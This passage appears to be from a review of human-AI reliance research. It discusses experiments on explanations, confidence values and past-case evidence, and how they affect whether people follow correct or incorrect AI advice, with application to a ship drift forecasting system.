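People's preferences are a weak guide to what helps them. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but offer no real help. Users' satisfaction did not depend on which kind they received or on how well they performed. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants as a group preferred explanations in ordinary language, and performed better with them than with maps of which features mattered. But the individuals who favoured the maps did not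 do best with maps. A literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a study in which users could prefer and trust an interface that made them perform worse than an alternative did.

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism of their field in *Evaluating XAI*. They point out that surveys and interviews capture users' beliefs and opinions, and that researchers have to check separately whether these go along with any change in behaviour. They also warn that online studies provide many participants but often data of doubtful quality, and recommend combining self-reports with measurements of behaviour. The operator interviews partly did this by having participants explain the measures. The car survey recorded only the opinions of people imagining a car they had never driven.

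In the 2020 article, van der Waa and colleagues call for experiments on how confidence measures affect adoption, use and task performance. Researchers could run one with ship operators, giving them a long series of simulated watches in which some forecasts are wrong. The operators would see the ICM, a softmax score or no confidence value, and the researchers would count how often operators leave the workstation when they should have stayed.

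## Experiments on whether people follow the right advice

Van der Waa's group came closest to such an experiment in *Evaluating XAI*, where they asked healthy volunteers to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes. A fictitious system advised the volunteers to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual before a meal. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a rule, for example that the advice would have been different above 30 degrees. A third saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where the opposite advice had.

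### Past cases as explanations

The researchers ran two experiments with 45 people each. The first tested how well participants understood the system's advice. After 18 practice situations, they saw 30 new ones, predicted the advice and picked which of the three displayed factors had decided it. People shown rules as explanations picked the right factor more often than the others, but people shown past cases did no better than people given no explanation (p = 0.796). Neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice. The task may have been too easy to show much benefit, since people without explanations found the deciding factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

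The second experiment tested what people did with advice that was right in two thirds of the trials. Participants first made 18 practice decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct. The system's errors followed a pattern that participants could in principle discover. For example, the dose should have been increased for heat above 26 degrees, but the system adjusted for heat only above 31.

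In the 30 test trials, people who saw past cases followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation (p < 0.001). People who saw rules also followed it more often than people who saw no explanation, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The three groups did not differ significantly in how many correct decisions they made (p = 0.192).

Van der Waa and colleagues counted how often people followed the advice, regardless of whether it was right. With only two possible doses, following the advice more often raises the score even if people do it blindly. Someone who follows a random 60% of the advice can expect to be right 53% of the time, and someone who follows a random 80% can expect to be right 60% of the time. So even a significant gain in correct decisions would not have proved that people had learned to tell good advice from bad.

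Each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also excluded one participant in the rules group who had followed the advice only a third of the time. The exclusion changed the results, and it matters most for the finding about rules, which was already borderline.

Participants never saw a confidence value, so the experiment tested past cases as explanations, not the ICM. Each explanation gave one case for the advice and one against, however strong the evidence was. With the ICM, an operator might see that 17 of 20 similar cases support the forecast one night and only 11 of 20 on another. This difference in support is the information most likely to help people decide when to reject advice, and the insulin explanations omitted it.

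A count of how often people follow advice includes people who would have made the same choice without it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, avoided this problem by asking for an answer before and after the advice. Their 274 participants identified birds in 12 photographs, with help from a program that was right about seven of them. Some participants also saw the two training pictures that the program's neural network treated as most similar to the photograph. The ICM selects cases in a similar way, but these pictures had no species names, so participants couldn't tell from them whether the same answer had been correct before. Others saw the photograph with highlights on the features that most influenced the network, or saw both kinds of explanation.

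| Explanation | Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar pictures | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Taken together, the two groups shown similar pictures accepted correct advice significantly more often than the group shown highlighted features. They also gave up correct answers significantly more often than people given no explanation. The analysis was exploratory and the margins of error are wide (the second difference could be from 1 to 25 percentage points), but the pattern fits the insulin result. Examples seem to make advice more persuasive, whether it is right or wrong.

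In a second task, participants had to guess the program's answer from the explanation alone. When the program was wrong, they guessed correctly about 34 percentage points more often with good example pictures than with good highlighting. So examples helped people predict the program's answers but did not make them better at rejecting its mistakes. This counts against the argument that understanding a system leads to appropriate reliance.

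Other ways of improving reliance have also had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, and classed the effects as positive in seven, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22, so these experiments provide little evidence about experienced operators.

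### Showing a confidence value

Researchers were already testing confidence values when the ICM article appeared. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reported an early experiment. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), participants accepted recommendations more often when the program's confidence was high, but their decisions did not improve. They struggled with the same cases as the program, so their own judgement was poor in the cases where low confidence was a reason to rely on it.

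The ship's operator is better placed, because an operator who doubts the forecast can stay at the workstation and watch without needing a better forecast of their own.

More recent experiments have also found little benefit from a confidence number alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. The program was right about six puzzles in ten. People without help solved 24.6%, and the four groups that saw the program's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that also saw the program's probability for each possible answer did best, but the four groups did not differ significantly.

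In a second experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the program's answer. Both groups would have done better by always accepting that answer, which was right 60% of the time. People who read an explanation from a language model got 72.5% right. Each group had only 20 people, so these experiments can't rule out a modest benefit from probabilities.

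Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a simple rule would have done on the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the program's answer when the gap between its two highest probabilities was large enough, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It would have got 69.5% right, while the participants, who saw the same probabilities, got 60.5%. The researchers worked this out after the experiment, so a threshold fixed in advance might do less well. Still, the result suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that people did not use, and it supports letting the ship's system apply the threshold itself.

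A poor confidence signal can make decisions worse. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, in which a person told an AI model which puzzle piece to place. Participants said whether they would accept each placement, in most versions without seeing the board. With the model's original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and 79% of the correct ones. When the messages also described the chosen piece precisely, they accepted only 57% of the wrong placements and still accepted 79% of the correct ones.

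The researchers then added expressions of doubt to these descriptions. In one version, they used the right answers to add doubt to about half of the wrong placements. Participants now accepted only 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of correct ones. In another version, doubt appeared whenever the model's uncertainty was high. Participants accepted 50% of wrong placements and 60% of correct ones, so they told the two apart less well than people who read the same descriptions without the doubt. The model's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying errors in these exchanges, but participants had no way of knowing that.

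These participants only reported what they would do, but the result suggests that an operator who takes poorly targeted warnings seriously could do worse than one who never sees them.

### Learning what the number means

People can get better at using a confidence value if they see how the advice turns out. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and said whether the AI was correct. They learned the answer immediately and earned a cent for each correct response.

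The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so watching them did not help. The AI was right half the time, and participants could only beat chance by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant one of four confidence signals. With the standard signal, the best strategy was to believe the AI when its confidence was above 50%. The best cut-off was 75% for the overconfident signal and 25% for the underconfident one. With the reversed signal, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

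| Signal | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident signal misled people at first. In the first ten trials they believed the AI in 62% of the cases where it was wrong, but by the last ten this had fallen to 19%.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is the chance that the participant gives the AI of being right, then

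log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the participant's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Someone who takes the stated confidence at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. After each trial, the participant adjusts both in proportion to the difference between *v* and what happened. At the start, participants treated a stated confidence of 50% as about a 65% chance of being right. After 50 trials with the overconfident signal, *b* had fallen to −1.9 and *w* had risen to about 2.8. With these values, a participant would treat a stated 50% as a 13% chance of being right, and a stated 80% as an 88% chance.

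The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of the people who received it as non-learners, because their accuracy in the last 20 trials did not exceed 60%. In the other three groups, fewer than 15% were non-learners. By the end, the non-learners with the reversed signal had an average *w* of almost exactly zero, which means that they had stopped using the number but had not worked out that high confidence was a bad sign.

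This gives some support to the claim that a confidence measure has to be predictable. People start out expecting higher confidence to mean that the advice is more likely to be right, and many can't replace that expectation even with immediate feedback. But Li and Steyvers tested only whether people could learn what a given confidence value implied about the advice, not whether they could foresee changes in the value, as the ICM requires. They also kept the relationship between the value and the advice fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how people cope with a value that changes erratically.

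The results are fairly reassuring about the ICM's scale. An operator who reads 0.6 as 60% when it means 80% is in the same position as someone given an underconfident signal, and people quickly learned to correct for that.

However, the participants had ideal conditions for learning. They saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. TNO's drift network is wrong in 3.41% of cases, so an operator would see fewer than two errors in 50 forecasts. The operator would need about 730 forecasts to see 25 errors, or roughly 183 hours at one forecast every 15 minutes. The signal in the experiment was also unusually informative, since someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

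Users who get no feedback have only their initial assumptions to rely on, and the first ten trials give some idea of how they might behave. Li and Steyvers suggest that designers could tolerate some miscalibration if people can learn to correct for it. That may be reasonable for a system that gives quick feedback and makes frequent errors, but designers of a ship's forecast should test its statistical calibration before anyone uses it.

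### Explaining the confidence value

If people can't learn from feedback, an explanation of the confidence value might help them. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) cite the ICM and propose a different kind of explanation, a counterfactual, which describes what would have to be different for the result to change. In one of their examples, a program predicts with 57.8% confidence that a service worker earns less than $50,000 a year, and its confidence would be 30.1% if the same person were a manager. The method looks for the smallest change to the case that moves confidence past a chosen level without changing the prediction. On the ship, it might show how much stronger the wind would have to be for confidence to drop below 50%.

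Le and colleagues tested this with 180 people, half of them on predictions about income and half on predictions about employees leaving a company. One group in each half saw no explanation, a second saw counterfactual examples in a table, and a third saw a graph of how confidence changed with one attribute. In each of ten questions, participants chose which of three people the program would be most confident about. They gained one point for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one, so guessing would lose points on average.

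Both kinds of explanation improved scores on both topics. Such scores are a good measure of whether people can predict a confidence value, and researchers could use them for the ICM. But the comparison was a rather weak test of the explanations, because people without them saw nothing about how confidence varied, while the others saw how it changed with the attributes in the question.

Both kinds of explanation also raised trust, which Le and colleagues measured with a questionnaire. The study did not measure reliance, because participants never had to decide whether to accept a prediction. More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the program too little before, and the explanations might have raised trust in a much worse program just as much.

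Participants' comments showed that some people looked for the example closest to the case in the question and missed the overall trend. In one question about daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247, a participant chose 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the example, although confidence rose as pay fell. Le and colleagues therefore advise caution with examples of continuous quantities, except where the underlying model is case-based. The ICM's confidence value comes from cases, so a user who reasons from the nearest one is at least roughly following its method.

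Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured what people decided. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, such as a conflict between two pieces of evidence. Another group read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read neither. Everyone could open the two documents the system had used, and then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

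The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict (p = 0.164), whether the verdict was right or wrong. People given explanations of the uncertainty used 32% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39% for those given explanations of the verdict and 36% for those given no explanation. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing. The system's certainty percentages could also be puzzling. For example, it labelled one claim false with 31% certainty, which sounds as though the claim was probably true.

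Warren and colleagues chose claims so that right and wrong verdicts were equally likely to have high certainty. The certainty percentage therefore didn't help people decide whether to use a verdict, but they still followed it, using 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. The design made this a hard test for explanations of uncertainty, which might help more when the percentage they explain is a good guide.

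Participants were still much better than chance at choosing which verdicts to use, using 73% of the correct ones and 36% of the wrong ones. They most often said they had based their decisions on the documents, and almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim. People who trusted the system more tended to rely less on this evidence, which is another reason not to treat higher trust as a success. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI, also found that confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched answers. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

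These findings favour the ICM's practice of letting users open the past cases behind a confidence value. But past cases are less direct evidence than a document about a claim, which can show that the verdict is wrong. An operator who sees that the ship drifted on a past night still has to judge whether that night was like tonight in the ways that matter for the forecast.
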